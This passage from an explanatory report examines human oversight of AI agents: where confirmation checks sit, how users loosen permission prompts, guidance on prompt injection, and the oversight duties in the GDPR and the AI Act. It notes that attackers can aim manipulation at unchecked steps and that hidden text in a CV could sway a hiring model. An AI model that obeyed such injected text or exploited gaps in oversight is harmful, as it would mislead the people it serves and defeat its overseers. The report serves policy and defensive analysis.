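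Compulsory checks matter even more when someone is attacking the agent. The schedule is based on the agent's usual error rate for each step, but an attacker can choose where to cause an error. As agents become more accurate, the schedule includes fewer checks, so a manipulated step is more likely to go unchecked.

### Where people put their checks

Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent products and found that requests for confirmation were extremely rare. Most products ran the whole task without stopping. Some paused for missing information, such as a password or payment details, but not to have the user check their work so far.

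Claude Code asked for permission by default, but many users reduced how often it asked. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. And 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about commands. A company that counts these prompts as human oversight may therefore have much less oversight than its written policy implies.

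The three companies in Vorwerck's article use auto mode for most coding but keep people involved in particular places:

- At Nuro, the engineer reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Engineers there also ban the most dangerous commands outright.
- At Gusto, one engineer checks every action by hand when Claude is working on production infrastructure.
- At Garner Health, a platform manager set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

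These are sensible places for a check, because a sent message is hard to take back and a production failure affects customers. But Anthropic chose satisfied customers for the article, and some of these practices are one engineer's habits. The article, the product review and the usage data show what some users do, but not how common each practice is among organisations.

### What guidance and law require

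In non-binding advice published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain even after they buy or build defences, and to be wary of products marketed as stopping it. Designers should concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. The article also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

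The steps in that article don't include human approval, but the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends it for high-risk actions, including changing access permissions and sharing data.

OWASP published a separate list of risks for agents in December 2025. One entry covers false signals that spread through automated steps and do more damage as they go, and another covers confident explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP also called for human oversight and introduced the principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task needs. OWASP therefore treats human approval as both a safeguard and a possible point of failure, which fits the evidence on reviewers.

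#### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has been binding since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

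A refused refund for a kettle is probably too minor to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, but a refused loan or job application could qualify. The article protects the person being judged. It does little for a company that a fraudster has tricked into approving a request, since the fraudster won't contest the decision.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would no longer treat the decisions covered by Article 22 as prohibited with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital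 Omnibus*, that talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. The existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

#### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The amount of oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A person doesn't have to approve every decision, except when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data. Two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

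These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the Software Improvement Group, the new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into products that other EU rules already cover | Medical devices, machinery, toys | 2 August 2028 |

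A model that ranks job applicants would normally fall into the stand-alone group, so hidden text in a CV could affect a system that Article 14 covers. The refund desk probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for this as unevenly divided between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. Awareness alone may do little, since in Li and colleagues' experiment few people who saw only a general warning noticed the attack. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so an organisation that wants to know whether its oversight is effective must test its reviewers.

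### The argument over how much to automate

People who want more automation say that constant approval is tedious and provides little protection. A Nuro engineer told Vorwerck, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time". Anthropic argues that approval prompts make developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day while they are trying to do something else. It says auto mode should be compared with the average user clicking through prompts, not with an ideal reviewer. Vorwerck adds that once agents work for hours or run in parallel, human review becomes the bottleneck.

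People who want less automation start from the harm a decision could do. David C would keep language models out of some systems because prompt injection may never be fully preventable. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi focuses on the people affected by automated decisions and calls Article 22 a key safeguard against harmful ones. Someone turned down for a loan may want an explanation and a chance to object even if the software makes fewer mistakes than a bank clerk.

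The two sides are often talking about different decisions. Anthropic's comparison with real users is a strong argument against routine prompts for a developer's own commands, because the developer benefits from the speed and can often undo a mistake. The argument is much weaker when a wrong verdict harms someone who had no say in the decision to automate.

Both situations arise at the refund desk. The shop loses money when the model wrongly approves a claim, so it has a reason to find the right amount of review. But the customer bears the loss from a wrong refusal, and a shop that looked only at fraud losses might be tempted to refuse more claims. The shop could protect customers by letting anyone with a refused claim ask for a person to review it. If 20 customers a day did so and each appeal took five minutes, the clerk's time would cost $50 a day.
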